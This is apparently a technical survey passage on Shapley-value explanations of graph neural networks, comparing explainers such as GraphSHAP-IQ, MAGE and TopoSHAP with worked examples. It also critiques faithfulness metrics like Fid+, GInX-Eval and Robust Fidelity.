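GStarX won on four of the six datasets, but its largest lead, on MUTAG, was measured on only 20 test molecules. GStarX took 31 seconds per molecule on BBBP, compared with 76 for SubgraphX and 3 for GraphSVX. The methods also differ in how they mask nodes and choose explanations, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test GStarX with the Shapley value in place of the HN value, so the results don't show that the HN value is responsible for the lead.

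Chemists regard the NO₂ group as the cause of mutagenicity, but in one MUTAG example GStarX selected only its oxygen atoms. The GNN's confidence was higher on these atoms alone than on the full molecule, with a Fid− of −0.234, compared with −0.143 for the complete NO₂ groups. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the oxygen atoms are enough for this GNN's prediction. That may well be right, and if so, it is a good example of why judging explanations against known chemistry can mislead. But GStarX excludes inputs like this handful of unconnected atoms when it computes its scores, so the GNN's confidence may also be an accident.

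Bui and colleagues' comparison also gave mixed results. GStarX had higher fidelity than SubgraphX on both sentence datasets, but its F1 score for finding the planted pattern in BA-2Motifs was 0.18, compared with 0.62 for SubgraphX.

### Which axioms the restrictions give up

The a–b–c example shows what each method gives up. SubgraphX doesn't score the three nodes together, so its row shows the result when explanations are limited to at most two nodes.

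| Method | Result for a, b, c | Shapley axioms given up | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | a–b, b–c, a and c tie at 1/2 | Efficiency, if distant nodes are left out | A connected explanation, scored as a unit |
| L-Shapley, $k=1$ | 0, 0, 0 | Efficiency and symmetry | Few model runs if $k$ is small |
| C-Shapley, corrected weights | 1/3, 0, 1/3 | Efficiency and symmetry | Even fewer runs on sparse graphs |
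| Myerson value | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Dummy and symmetry | Credit for connecting nodes, no runs on disconnected graphs |
| HN value | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | Dummy and symmetry | The same, with more credit for central nodes |

SubgraphX satisfies all four axioms within the game it defines for each candidate. But if that game leaves out distant nodes, the Shapley values don't account for the whole prediction. SubgraphX also can't return only a and c, because they aren't connected, so it may add b even though b contributes nothing.

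The Myerson value satisfies every axiom in the restricted game, and can violate them only when they refer to the model's actual outputs. Bui and colleagues replace the dummy axiom with a weaker one, which covers only nodes that add no more than their own value whenever they join others to form a connected subgraph. Node b isn't such a node, because it joins two pieces worth 0 into a path worth 1. Symmetry fails because a node's Myerson value also depends on its position in the graph. If the model outputs 1 whenever at least two of the three nodes are present, all three contribute equally, but their Myerson values are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

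A loss of efficiency is fairly easy to notice by adding up the scores and comparing the total with the prediction. This check doesn't reveal violations of the dummy axiom, which are harder to detect because the Myerson values of a connected graph add up correctly even when some of the credit goes to nodes that the model ignores.

A method can also favour connected coalitions without giving up any axiom. Heidari and Rabusseau train their surrogate on a mixture of coalitions, some drawn uniformly by size and others grown from neighbour to neighbour to stay connected. The mixture affects only where the surrogate is most accurate. The Shapley values it returns still refer to the unrestricted game, so a surrogate that fitted the a–b–c example perfectly would give b a value of zero.

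## Exact Shapley values and interactions between nodes

A list of node scores cannot show whether nodes matter separately or only together. Suppose one model outputs 1 when all six atoms of a ring are present and 0 otherwise, while another adds 1/6 for each atom present. Every atom has a Shapley value of 1/6 in both models. But removing one atom from the complete ring lowers the first model's output from 1 to 0 and the second model's output from 1 to 5/6.

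Redundancy causes the same problem. If the output is 1 whenever at least one of two atoms is present, each atom has a Shapley value of 1/2, just as it would if the output were 1 only when both were present. To tell these cases apart, an explanation has to score groups of nodes as well as single ones.

### Möbius and Shapley interactions

The Möbius interaction of a set of nodes $S$ is the part of the output that requires all of $S$ and that no smaller subset accounts for:

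$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

For two nodes, the interaction is $v(\{a,b\})-v(\{a\})-v(\{b\})$. It is 1 if the model needs both nodes, −1 if either is enough, and 0 if each adds 1/2 independently. Positive values indicate synergy and negative values indicate redundancy.

The value of any coalition is the sum of the Möbius interactions of all its subsets, so the interactions describe the game completely. They are also the weights in the first section's argument that the axioms allow only one attribution. The members of a set share its interaction equally, which gives a short formula for the Shapley value:

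$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

Suppose a model is applied to a molecule with three atoms, a, b and c. It outputs 1 for a alone, 1 for a and c, 3 for a and b, 6 for all three, and 0 for any coalition that excludes a. The nonzero Möbius interactions are 1 for a, 3 − 1 = 2 for the pair a–b, and 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 for all three atoms. The Shapley value of a is 1 + 2/2 + 3/3 = 3.

A graph with $n$ nodes has $2^n$ Möbius interactions, far too many to read. Shapley interactions summarise them by scoring only groups of up to $k$ nodes. For a pair, the Shapley interaction index averages the joint effect

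$$\Delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

over coalitions $T$ of the other nodes. For a–b this effect is 2 without c and 5 with it, so the index is 3.5. These pair scores don't add up to the prediction together with the Shapley values. One common variant, 2-SII, restores the total by subtracting half of each node's pair scores from its Shapley value. The Shapley–Taylor index instead leaves each single node with its Möbius interaction and divides every larger interaction equally among the pairs it contains.

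| Score | a | b | c | a–b | a–c | b–c | a–b–c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius interactions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 2 | 1 | | | | |
| 2-SII | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | |
| Shapley–Taylor, pairs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | |

Each row adds up to the model's output of 6. Under 2-SII, b and c have negative scores even though adding either atom never lowers the output. Their single scores can only be interpreted together with the pair scores. Readers can easily forget this when a figure colours atoms red and green.

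### How GraphSHAP-IQ avoids most coalitions

Muschalik and colleagues designed GraphSHAP-IQ to compute all these scores exactly for graph classification and regression. The players are the nodes. Absent nodes keep their edges, but a fixed vector replaces their features, by default the mean feature vector of the graph's nodes. For classification, the value function is the logit of the predicted class. Converting logits to probabilities would create further interactions.

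The method relies on the fact that node $i$'s final representation has no interactions that extend beyond the node's receptive field $R_i$. Masking a node $j$ outside $R_i$ cannot change this representation. If a set $S$ includes $j$, each subset of $S$ that lacks $j$ has a counterpart that adds $j$. Both subsets produce the same representation of node $i$, but they enter the formula for $m(S)$ with opposite signs, so their terms cancel and $m(S)$ is zero.

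A linear readout preserves this property. If the output is a weighted sum of the final node representations, its Möbius interactions are the same weighted sum of theirs. An interaction can then be nonzero only if its nodes all lie within a single receptive field. GraphSHAP-IQ runs the GNN once for each subset of each receptive field, skipping duplicates, and gets every interaction from these outputs. The number of model calls is at most

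$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}2^{|R_i|}.$$

The proof also holds for other ways of masking, as long as changes outside a receptive field don't affect the node at its centre. Deleting nodes violates this condition in a GCN, because its weights depend on node degrees.

For example, in a one-layer model on the path 1–2–3–4, the nodes' receptive fields are {1,2}, {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} and {3,4}. The two larger fields contain the other two. They have eight subsets each and share four of them, so GraphSHAP-IQ needs 8 + 8 − 4 = 12 coalitions instead of 16. It skips the four that include both node 1 and node 4, one of which is the whole graph.

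Suppose every node has the feature 1, and masking sets it to 0. Each node adds up its own and its neighbours' features, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with 0. The readout sums the four results. The model outputs 4 for {1,2,3}, 4 for {2,3,4} and 2 for {2,3}. Since no interaction includes both end nodes, the output for the whole path must be 4 + 4 − 2 = 6, which matches the model's actual output. The Shapley values are 7/6 for each end node and 11/6 for each middle node, which add up to 6.

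### How much this saves

For a molecule of 30 atoms and a two-layer GCN, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 model calls, compared with about a billion for all coalitions. Muschalik and colleagues counted the calls for eight chemical and biological datasets. The table shows roughly how many times fewer calls GraphSHAP-IQ needs on six of them:

| Dataset | Average nodes | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
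| COX2 | 41 | 10⁹ | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |
| BZR | 36 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| PROTEINS | 39 | 10⁵ | 10³ | 10² |
| ENZYMES | 33 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 10³ |
| Mutagenicity | 30 | 10⁵ | 10⁴ | 10² |
| Benzene | 21 | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10² |

A large reduction in model calls doesn't always make the computation feasible. COX2 and PROTEINS graphs have similar numbers of nodes, but PROTEINS graphs are much denser. With three layers, a 10⁶-fold reduction leaves about two million calls for a 41-node COX2 graph, while a 10²-fold reduction still leaves over five billion for a 39-node PROTEINS graph.

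The number of layers matters because the receptive field grows quickly with each layer, and the number of subsets doubles with every node. If an atom and those around it each have four bonds and there are no rings, the atom's receptive field contains 5 atoms with one layer, 17 with two and 53 with three. These have 32, about 131,000 and about 9 quadrillion subsets, respectively.

When exact computation takes too much compute, GraphSHAP-IQ can be limited to interactions up to a chosen size. It then assigns any part of a receptive field's output that these interactions don't account for to that field as a whole, so the scores still add up to the prediction. This approximation worked better than sampling methods when most interactions involved few nodes. Knowing which interactions are zero also improved most of the sampling methods, but only for groups of nodes, since every single node lies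 in at least one receptive field.

The exact scores also show what the GNNs had learned. In a 21-atom molecule with a benzene ring, the largest positive Möbius interaction was among all six of the ring's carbon atoms. In the 30-atom molecule, which the GCN correctly classified as mutagenic, interactions along the bonds of the NO₂ groups contributed more than the nitrogen atoms did on their own.

The model in the benzene example had three layers, the minimum for such an interaction when the readout is linear. Opposite atoms in an isolated six-atom ring are three links apart, so no receptive field in a two-layer network covers the whole ring. Two-layer GINs still recognised molecules containing benzene rings with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for three-layer GINs. They must have relied on smaller groups of atoms or on the graph structure, which feature masking leaves in place. A chemist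 who expects a good explanation to highlight the ring as a unit could therefore reject one that is faithful to the model.

### Why the readout matters

GraphSHAP-IQ requires a GNN to pool its node representations linearly, for example by summing or averaging them, and then apply a single linear layer. Muschalik and colleagues point out that many GNNs use this design without losing accuracy. The method doesn't work for GNNs that take the maximum over nodes or use a multi-layer network after pooling.

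In the path example, suppose the readout squares the sum. The outputs for {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} and {2,3} become 16, 16 and 4, so the 12 coalitions give a prediction of 16 + 16 − 4 = 28 for the whole path, but the model outputs 36. The gap of 8 comes from interactions that include both end nodes, even though messages from one end can't reach the other. A user can run the same check on a real GNN with one extra model call. A gap proves that distant nodes interact, but they may also interact when there is no gap, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

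Muschalik and colleagues compared a linear readout with a nonlinear two-layer readout on mutagenicity, using two-layer GCNs of similar accuracy. The nonlinear readout produced substantially different Möbius interactions, including some among nodes that shared no receptive field. Scores for single nodes and pairs remained similar, and both models relied on the NO₂ group. The choice of readout may therefore matter much more for claims about which atoms work together than for a ranking of atoms.

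This affects explainers that save time by considering only nearby nodes. In node classification, GraphSVX and GNNShap lose little or nothing by ignoring nodes outside the receptive field. In graph classification, SubgraphX considers only nodes up to $L$ links away, although nodes up to $2L$ links apart can interact. In the path example with the linear readout, it would therefore miss the interaction between nodes 1 and 3 and, with exact averaging, give node 1 a score of 1 instead of 7/6.

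With a linear readout, extending the limit to $2L$ links solves the problem, because no interaction that includes a given node extends beyond that distance. The same limit works for L-Shapley. Muschalik and colleagues write that L-Shapley is exact for graph predictions only if it uses all coalitions, but their theorem implies that a radius of $2L$ is enough. On small molecules, the difference between using this radius and using all coalitions is often slight, since six links from an atom may cover most of the molecule.

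With a nonlinear readout, there is no fixed distance beyond which interactions between nodes can safely be ignored. Muschalik and colleagues warn that SubgraphX, GStarX and MAGE (Bui and colleagues) implicitly treat interactions outside the receptive fields as negligible, and they advise checking this assumption.

### Pairs of nodes and connected motifs

MAGE uses pair scores to find several important groups of nodes at once. Bui and colleagues define these scores with the Myerson–Taylor index, which applies the Shapley–Taylor index for pairs to Myerson's restricted game, where a disconnected coalition has a value equal to the sum of its connected components' values. They estimate the index by sampling. MAGE then searches for non-overlapping connected subgraphs, called motifs, with a limit on their number and total size. A motif's score is the sum of its node and pair scores, and the search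 maximises the sum of the motif scores' absolute values. Using absolute values lets MAGE also return motifs that count against the prediction, which most graph explainers ignore.

The restriction to connected coalitions changes which pairs get credit. In the earlier example of a path a–b–c, the model outputs 1 if a and c are both present, regardless of b. The ordinary Shapley–Taylor index gives the entire credit of 1 to the pair a–c. The Myerson–Taylor index gives 1/3 to each of the three pairs, so two-thirds of the credit goes to pairs that include b, even though the model ignores it.

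The Myerson–Taylor index and GraphSHAP-IQ both reduce the number of model calls, but only GraphSHAP-IQ preserves the original game. It skips coalitions whose outputs it can calculate from others, whereas the Myerson–Taylor index replaces the model's outputs for disconnected coalitions with sums that may differ from those outputs. On the path 1–2–3–4, the Myerson–Taylor index requires outputs for 10 connected subgraphs and the empty coalition, one fewer than the 12 coalitions GraphSHAP-IQ requires.

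Pair scores also describe large groups imperfectly. If a model outputs 1 only for a complete six-atom ring, each of the ring's 15 pairs gets 1/15. MAGE would then correctly score the full ring 1, but it would score any five of its atoms 10/15, or 0.67, although the model outputs 0 for them. Adding up the atoms' Shapley values is worse, because it would score the five atoms 0.83.

Bui and colleagues tested MAGE on ten datasets and three GNN architectures against seven other explainers. They report explanation accuracy up to 27.55% higher than the best competitor's. But locating a motif more accurately doesn't show that the GNN treats the motif's nodes as a unit.

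### Exact values for an approximate model

TN-SHAP-G, the surrogate method of Heidari and Rabusseau, also works with nonlinear readouts and with models that don't pass messages. It treats the outputs for all $2^n$ coalitions as one table and fits a compressed version to a small sample of them. The compressed version is a tensor network, a set of small tables, one per node, linked along the edges of the graph. The size of the links limits how much information about one part of the graph can affect another. This suits models whose interactions are mostly local, but strong long-range interactions require larger links and more samples.

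To get Shapley values from the surrogate, Heidari and Rabusseau use a classical formula. Let $\tilde v(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ be the expected output if each node $i$ is present with probability $z_i$, independently of the others. Then

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\tilde v}{\partial z_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

For the three-atom molecule above, $\tilde v=z_a+2z_az_b+3z_az_bz_c$. When all probabilities equal $t$, the derivative with respect to $z_a$ is $1+2t+3t^2$. Its integral from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value of a, which is 3. For $n$ nodes, the derivative is a polynomial of degree at most $n-1$, so $n$ evaluations of the surrogate determine the integral exactly. Second derivatives give the pair scores in the same way.

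The results are exact for the surrogate but not for the GNN. If the surrogate's error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every coalition, the Shapley values are off by at most $2\varepsilon$ and the interaction index of $k$ nodes by at most $2^k\varepsilon$. This bound loosens as groups get larger, and interactions were also harder to recover in practice. On Mutagenicity graphs with up to 20 nodes, the average cosine similarity with the exact values was 0.993 for single nodes and 0.969 for pairs. For groups of three, it was 0.48 when the training coalitions were uniformly random and 0.91 when the sample included coalitions that differed by an edge or a triangle.

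Heidari and Rabusseau report that the surrogate needed about 50 model calls to reach a similarity above 0.95, compared with 500 for sampling random orders and 5,000 for SHAP-IQ, a sampling method for interactions. However, fitting the surrogate was slow. On 20 small Mutagenicity graphs, TN-SHAP-G took 197.8 seconds for a single explanation and GraphSHAP-IQ took 11.6. TN-SHAP-G became faster at between 20 and 50 repeated queries about the same graph.

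That comparison favours TN-SHAP-G because it counts GraphSHAP-IQ's full computation again for every query. GraphSHAP-IQ could instead store the Möbius interactions from its first run and convert them to whatever scores the user wants next. TN-SHAP-G is more useful where GraphSHAP-IQ doesn't apply or would need too many calls. On PROTEINS graphs with up to 600 nodes, the surrogate explained over 80% of the variance in the GNN's outputs on unseen coalitions, but there are no exact Shapley values to compare with at that size.

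*QGShap* estimates Shapley values with a simulated quantum algorithm, but it still runs the GNN on every coalition. Its two experiments on graphs of at most eight nodes took 31 and 42 hours.

### Making a ring a player

Another way to capture the joint effect of a ring is to give the ring its own score. *TopoSHAP* (Papillon and Miolane, 2026) explains topological neural networks, which extend GNNs by also keeping representations of larger structures such as rings. The players are the atoms, bonds and rings. Removing one sets its features to zero, cuts its links to other players and excludes it from the readout. With this many players, TopoSHAP usually has to estimate the Shapley values by sampling. It also has a greedy pruning method that needs less computation and repeatedly drops the player whose removal lowers the output least.

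A ring's score can be misleading if the ring carries information about its atoms. A ring's features are usually the sum of its atoms' features, and the ring keeps them even when the atoms are absent. Papillon and Miolane found that explanations for benzene sometimes kept the ring and dropped its bonds. When they gave all rings and bonds the same constant features and retrained the models, the share of the ring's bonds that the explanations recovered rose from 0.40 to 0.86. The overlap with the annotated atoms improved on three of four datasets, but only slightly on one of the three.

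Papillon and Miolane compared TopoSHAP with other explainers on ordinary GNNs, using molecules with annotated motifs. The scores below are the number of atoms in both the explanation and the motif, divided by the number in at least one of them. Each method's score comes from the architecture, GCN or GIN, on which it did better.

| Method | Benzene | Fluoride–carbonyl | Mutagenicity | Alkane–carbonyl | Seconds per molecule |
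|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopoSHAP, Shapley values | 0.859 | 0.507 | 0.798 | 0.500 | 3.3–4.0 |
| TopoSHAP, greedy pruning | 0.969 | 0.340 | 0.480 | 0.354 | 0.33–0.67 |
| SubgraphX | 0.796 | 0.439 | 0.344 | 0.296 | 21–52 |
| PGExplainer | 0.642 | 0.555 | 0.290 | 0.205 | under 0.01, after training |
| GNNExplainer | 0.443 | 0.210 | 0.158 | 0.162 | 0.80–0.82 |

Greedy pruning did best on benzene, where the ring matters as a whole, but did worse than Shapley values on the other three datasets. It is fast because it needs at most $(n^2+n)/2$ model calls for $n$ players, or 465 for 30 players.

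The annotated motifs are a doubtful standard here. In the experiments with rings as players, greedy pruning found a set of the same size that supported the prediction more strongly than the annotated motif did in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the ring features. The models evidently responded to something other than the motif, at least when parts of the molecule were missing.

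### Exact answers to different questions

GraphSHAP-IQ removes sampling error, which matters when two nodes have similar scores or when a researcher wants to know how far an estimator such as KernelSHAP is off. Researchers still have to choose the value function. In the path t–a–b from the section on masking, changing the masking method reversed the ranking of a and b, although both sets of Shapley values were exact. Heidari and Rabusseau describe the baseline, the masking rule and the choice between Shapley and Myerson values as modelling decisions made before any computation.

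Papillon and Miolane computed exact Shapley values in two ways and got very different results. The players were six components of a topological network, each of which passes messages along one kind of connection, such as from bonds to atoms. Papillon and Miolane computed one set of values by switching off components in a briefly trained network, and the other by training a separate network for every coalition. Neither required sampling, because six components form only 64 coalitions. The correlation between the two sets was only 0.23, or 0.32 when the first set was based on a performance score, like the second, instead of logits. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in data and scoring. But the two games also measure different things, since a network that relies heavily on one component may learn to do without it when trained without that component from the start.

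A user can test how much the choice of substitute features for input nodes matters by running GraphSHAP-IQ once with zeros and once with means. This doubles the number of model calls. Neither run contains sampling error, so any change in the ranking must come from the substitute features.

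## Why faithfulness scores on graphs disagree

Researchers test graph explanations mainly by removing parts of the graph, by comparing the explanation with a planted motif, or by retraining the model on altered graphs. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Some of the disagreement comes from flaws in the tests, such as inputs that the model cannot handle, but some would remain without those flaws because the tests measure different relations between an explanation and a model.

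### Explanations as out-of-distribution inputs

Computing Fid− requires running the model on the explanation alone, which may be much smaller than any graph in its training data. In MUTAG, for example, the NO₂ group has only two bonds.

*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) plots how a GIN trained on MUTAG represents whole molecules and explanations. The explanations of a toxic molecule were valid toxic fragments, but they lay closer to the non-toxic molecules, and the GIN classified them as non-toxic. Fid− gives the explainer a bad score for this, but the GIN may never have learned to classify fragments. The plot doesn't rule out that the GIN also relies on the rest of the molecule, in which case the bad score is justified.

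Amara and colleagues also scored three artificial explainers: one that returns the annotated edges, one that scores edges at random, and one that inverts the annotation, ranking the relevant edges last. Their faithfulness score is 1 minus the average change in probability when the model receives only the explanation. The annotated edges scored only about 0.5 on all but one of the annotated datasets. Random scores did best on BA-2Motifs, and the inverted annotation did best by far on a set of handwritten digits converted to graphs.

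The difference in size probably explains part of this. The annotation covers about a quarter of the edges in the digit graphs, so its inverse keeps three-quarters and changes the input less. The result therefore shows the score is unreliable, but not how much of the problem is due to unfamiliar inputs.

### Retraining the model on what is left

GInX-Eval tries to make the cut-down graphs familiar to the model:

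1. Rank the edges of every graph with the explainer.
2. Remove the top 10% from all training and test graphs.
3. Fine-tune the trained GNN on the altered training graphs and measure its accuracy on the altered test graphs.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on.

The score at a removed fraction $t$ is

$$\text{GInX}(t)=1-\text{TestAcc}(t),$$

so it is high if the model can't recover from losing the edges. A second score rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

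$$\text{EdgeRank}=\sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\dots,0.8}(1-t)\,\big[\text{GInX}(t+0.1)-\text{GInX}(t)\big].$$

A 0.4 drop in accuracy adds 0.4 to EdgeRank if it comes from removing the first 10% of edges, but only 0.08 if it comes between 80% and 90% removal.

Amara and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial graphs, each with a planted motif that was either a house or a grid. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when they removed the irrelevant edges first, which confirms that unfamiliar inputs distort ordinary removal tests. With fine-tuning, removing irrelevant edges first did not reduce accuracy, while removing the motif first reduced it sharply.

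The drawback is that fine-tuning changes the model being explained. Suppose every toxic molecule contains two groups, P and Q, and the original GNN uses only P. A faithful explainer marks P. Once P is removed, the network learns to use Q during fine-tuning, so accuracy stays the same and GInX-Eval scores P as uninformative. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that correlated edges can hide a drop in accuracy this way. Such redundancy seems to be common, since accuracy on MUTAG was still 85% after they removed half of the edges at random. On all annotated datasets except one of benzene molecules, removing random edges harmed the fine-tuned model about as much as removing the annotated ones, so the score often doesn't distinguish a good explanation from a random one.

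Fine-tuning can also teach the network to predict the class from where edges were removed. If an explainer always cuts bonds around a nitrogen atom in toxic molecules and around a carbon atom in the others, the position of the cut reveals the class. Information also leaked when Amara and colleagues set the weights of removed edges to zero but left the edges in the graph. Accuracy fell about a tenth as much as when they deleted the edges, and they conclude that the model could still learn from the masked edges.

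GInX-Eval therefore measures how much information about the true label is in the removed edges but not in the remaining ones. This helps check whether a dataset's annotations matter, but it doesn't measure what the original model relied on. Amara and colleagues recommend it for validating other metrics, not for routine use, because of the computation it requires.

### Removing a few edges at random

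Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, leave the model alone and make the removals smaller. Let $\Psi(G)$ be the explanation of graph $G$, and let $E_\alpha$ pick each edge of a graph independently with probability $\alpha$. Robust Fidelity replaces Fid+ and Fid− with

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+}=\mathbb E\big[f(G)_y-f\big(G-E_{\alpha_1}(\Psi(G))\big)_y\big],$$

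$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-}=\mathbb E\big[f(G)_y-f\big(\Psi(G)+E_{\alpha_2}(G-\Psi(G))\big)_y\big].$$

The first score removes a random share $\alpha_1$ of the explanation's edges. The second keeps the explanation and a random share $\alpha_2$ of the other edges. With $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$ these are the original scores, and with $\alpha_1=0$ and $\alpha_2=1$ nothing changes and both scores are zero. Zheng and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.9, so each test graph lost about a tenth of the edges in one of the two parts, and they averaged over 50 draws. (The paper calls $\alpha$ an erasure probability, but in the formulas it is the probability of picking an edge.)

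One study tested the scores by dropping some edges from planted motifs and adding irrelevant ones. It then calculated the rank correlation between each score and the number of edits separating the damaged explanation from the original motif. More edits should mean a lower Fid+ and a higher Fid−.

| Model and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
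| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

The improvement is large for the GCN on MUTAG. On Tree-Grid, all the scores ranked the GIN's explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the GIN generalises poorly there. Another possibility is that the GIN doesn't use the planted grid, although the test is based on the assumption that it does.

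The near-perfect correlations also show only that the scores respond to missing motif edges, not that they respond to superfluous ones. Fidelity ignores the size of an explanation, so Zheng and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each amount of irrelevant edges and then averaged them. An explanation that consists of the whole graph still gets the best possible scores, and Zheng and colleagues say that their method can't solve this.

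Small removals can hide the effect of important edges. With $\alpha_1=0.1$, robust Fid+ removes nothing from a six-edge explanation in 53% of draws. Suppose an explanation contains two edges and the model needs only one of them, no matter which. Fid+ removes both and records the full drop, but robust Fid+ removes both in only 1% of draws, so it reports almost no effect. A low robust Fid+ can therefore mean that the edges are irrelevant or that the model can use one in place of another.

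F-Fidelity, a later method by some of the same researchers, combines partial removal with fine-tuning. It fine-tunes the model on inputs masked at random, without reference to any explanation, so the gaps can't reveal the class, as they can in GInX-Eval. It then scores every explainer on the same fine-tuned model, but that model still differs from the one a user wants explained. In the example with P and Q, random masking often removes P, so the network learns to use Q as well.

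### Does the GNN use the planted motif?

A planted motif seems to avoid these difficulties because the researcher knows how the labels arose. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) checked whether a GNN needs the motif. They trained a three-layer GCN on BA-Shapes, where each node is classed as the top, shoulder or bottom of a five-node house, or as outside any house. They gave the GCN different parts of the graph and measured the entropy of its output, which is lower when the prediction is more certain.

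| What the GCN sees | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| The whole receptive field | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Only the node itself | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For shoulder nodes, the GCN's predictions were slightly more certain with the whole receptive field than with the house. For top nodes, the house was hardly better than the node alone. For left shoulder nodes, the house nearly always led to the right class, but so did the triangle or the square within it, at similarly low entropy. An explainer that returned only the triangle might have found what the GCN uses, but it would score lower against the answer key because it missed the rest of the house.

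This evidence comes from one network, and an isolated house is itself an unfamiliar input. It shows that the house isn't automatically the right answer, but not which part the GCN uses. Himmelhuber and colleagues propose searching for the smallest motif that gives a correct prediction with certainty, and using that as the ground truth.

The way researchers score the match can also mislead. Many use the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge ranks above a randomly chosen non-motif edge. Suppose 6 of 106 edges belong to the motif and an explainer ranks them 7th to 12th. Each ranks above 94 of the 100 non-motif edges, so the score is 0.94, although the top six contain no motif edges. For shoulder nodes, GNNExplainer scored 0.98 on this measure but only 0.51 on the area under the precision–recall curve, which is stricter when relevant edges are rare.

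Researchers also often cut explanations to the known size of the motif, which reveals part of the correct answer. When Himmelhuber and colleagues cut GNNExplainer's output for top nodes to six edges, the GCN, given only the remaining subgraph, predicted a different class in 66% of cases.

### Different perturbations, different verdicts

Even among removal tests, the result depends on what the test removes. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) puts the existing scores into one framework. An explanation has high sufficiency if the output stays stable when the rest of the graph changes, and high necessity if the output changes when the explanation itself is changed. Each score is defined by how it measures change in the output and which changes to the graph it tries.

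They prove that changing this rule can move the score of one explanation across the entire range, depending on the model and the graph. For example, suppose a GNN counts nitrogen atoms and ignores bonds, and an explanation contains no nitrogen. Deleting bonds outside the explanation never changes the output, so the explanation looks perfectly sufficient. Deleting nitrogen atoms outside it does change the output, which shows that the explanation is not sufficient.

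Azzolin and colleagues ranked three GNNs by the sufficiency of their explanations, and the order changed when they switched perturbations. On unfamiliar test graphs, CIGA scored 85 to LECI's 83 under one perturbation and 86 to LECI's 88 under the other. The standard deviations were between 3 and 9 points, so these reversals may be noise, and the proof is stronger evidence than the experiment.

A second result is that Fid+ and robust Fid+ can fail to penalize superfluous edges. In a one-layer GNN on a line of nodes $u_1\leftarrow u_2\leftarrow\dots\leftarrow u_n$, only the edge from $u_2$ can affect the prediction for $u_1$. An explanation containing just that edge gets the same Fid+ score as one containing the whole line, because Fid+ removes every edge in the explanation and $u_1$ loses its only message either way. Robust Fid+ removes the relevant edge with the same probability in both cases,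 so it can't distinguish them either.

The remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges from the explanation. A test that deletes one edge always removes the relevant edge from a one-edge explanation, but does so only one time in ten when the explanation has ten edges. Azzolin and colleagues base the number of deleted edges on the average size of the graphs in the dataset. When they enlarged explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the new score fell from 54 to 34, while robust Fid+ rose slightly from 18 to 21.

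Perfect faithfulness can also be provably useless. In an injective GNN, which never maps different inputs to the same representation, any change in the receptive field alters the output at least slightly. The only perfectly faithful explanation is therefore the whole receptive field for a node's prediction, or the whole graph for a graph's prediction, whatever the GNN has learned, so a useful test has to tolerate small changes in the output. SHAP attributions are less exposed to this problem because they can give a distant node a tiny score, but the problem returns when a user keeps only the top ten.

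Averaging sufficiency and necessity doesn't resolve the disagreement. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that when faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, the smallest subgraph that determines the class scores zero on some tasks. Suppose a model classifies a molecule as toxic if it has at least one NO₂ group, and this molecule has two. Either group alone guarantees the prediction, but removing it changes nothing because the other remains, so its necessity and the harmonic mean are both 0.

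These proofs about scores and injective GNNs apply to post-hoc explainers, which explain a trained model from outside, as LIME and SHAP do. The experiments in the 2025 paper use modular networks, mostly self-explaining GNNs. A modular network has an extractor that selects a subgraph as the explanation and a classifier that predicts from that subgraph.

### Explanations that only encode the answer

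Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that a self-explaining GNN can be completely unfaithful, even though it seems faithful by design because its classifier sees only the explanation. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) had already found faithfulness far from perfect in practice.

In their example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the task is to predict whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also has one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then returns the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier predicts the answer from the returned node's colour. The network is always right, but its explanation never contains a red or blue node.

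Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the best possible accuracy with such explanations. They then trained networks to produce them. On MUTAG, the explanations from one network, SMGNN, matched the chosen irrelevant atoms with an F1 score of 95%. Its accuracy was 78%, compared with 79% after normal training.

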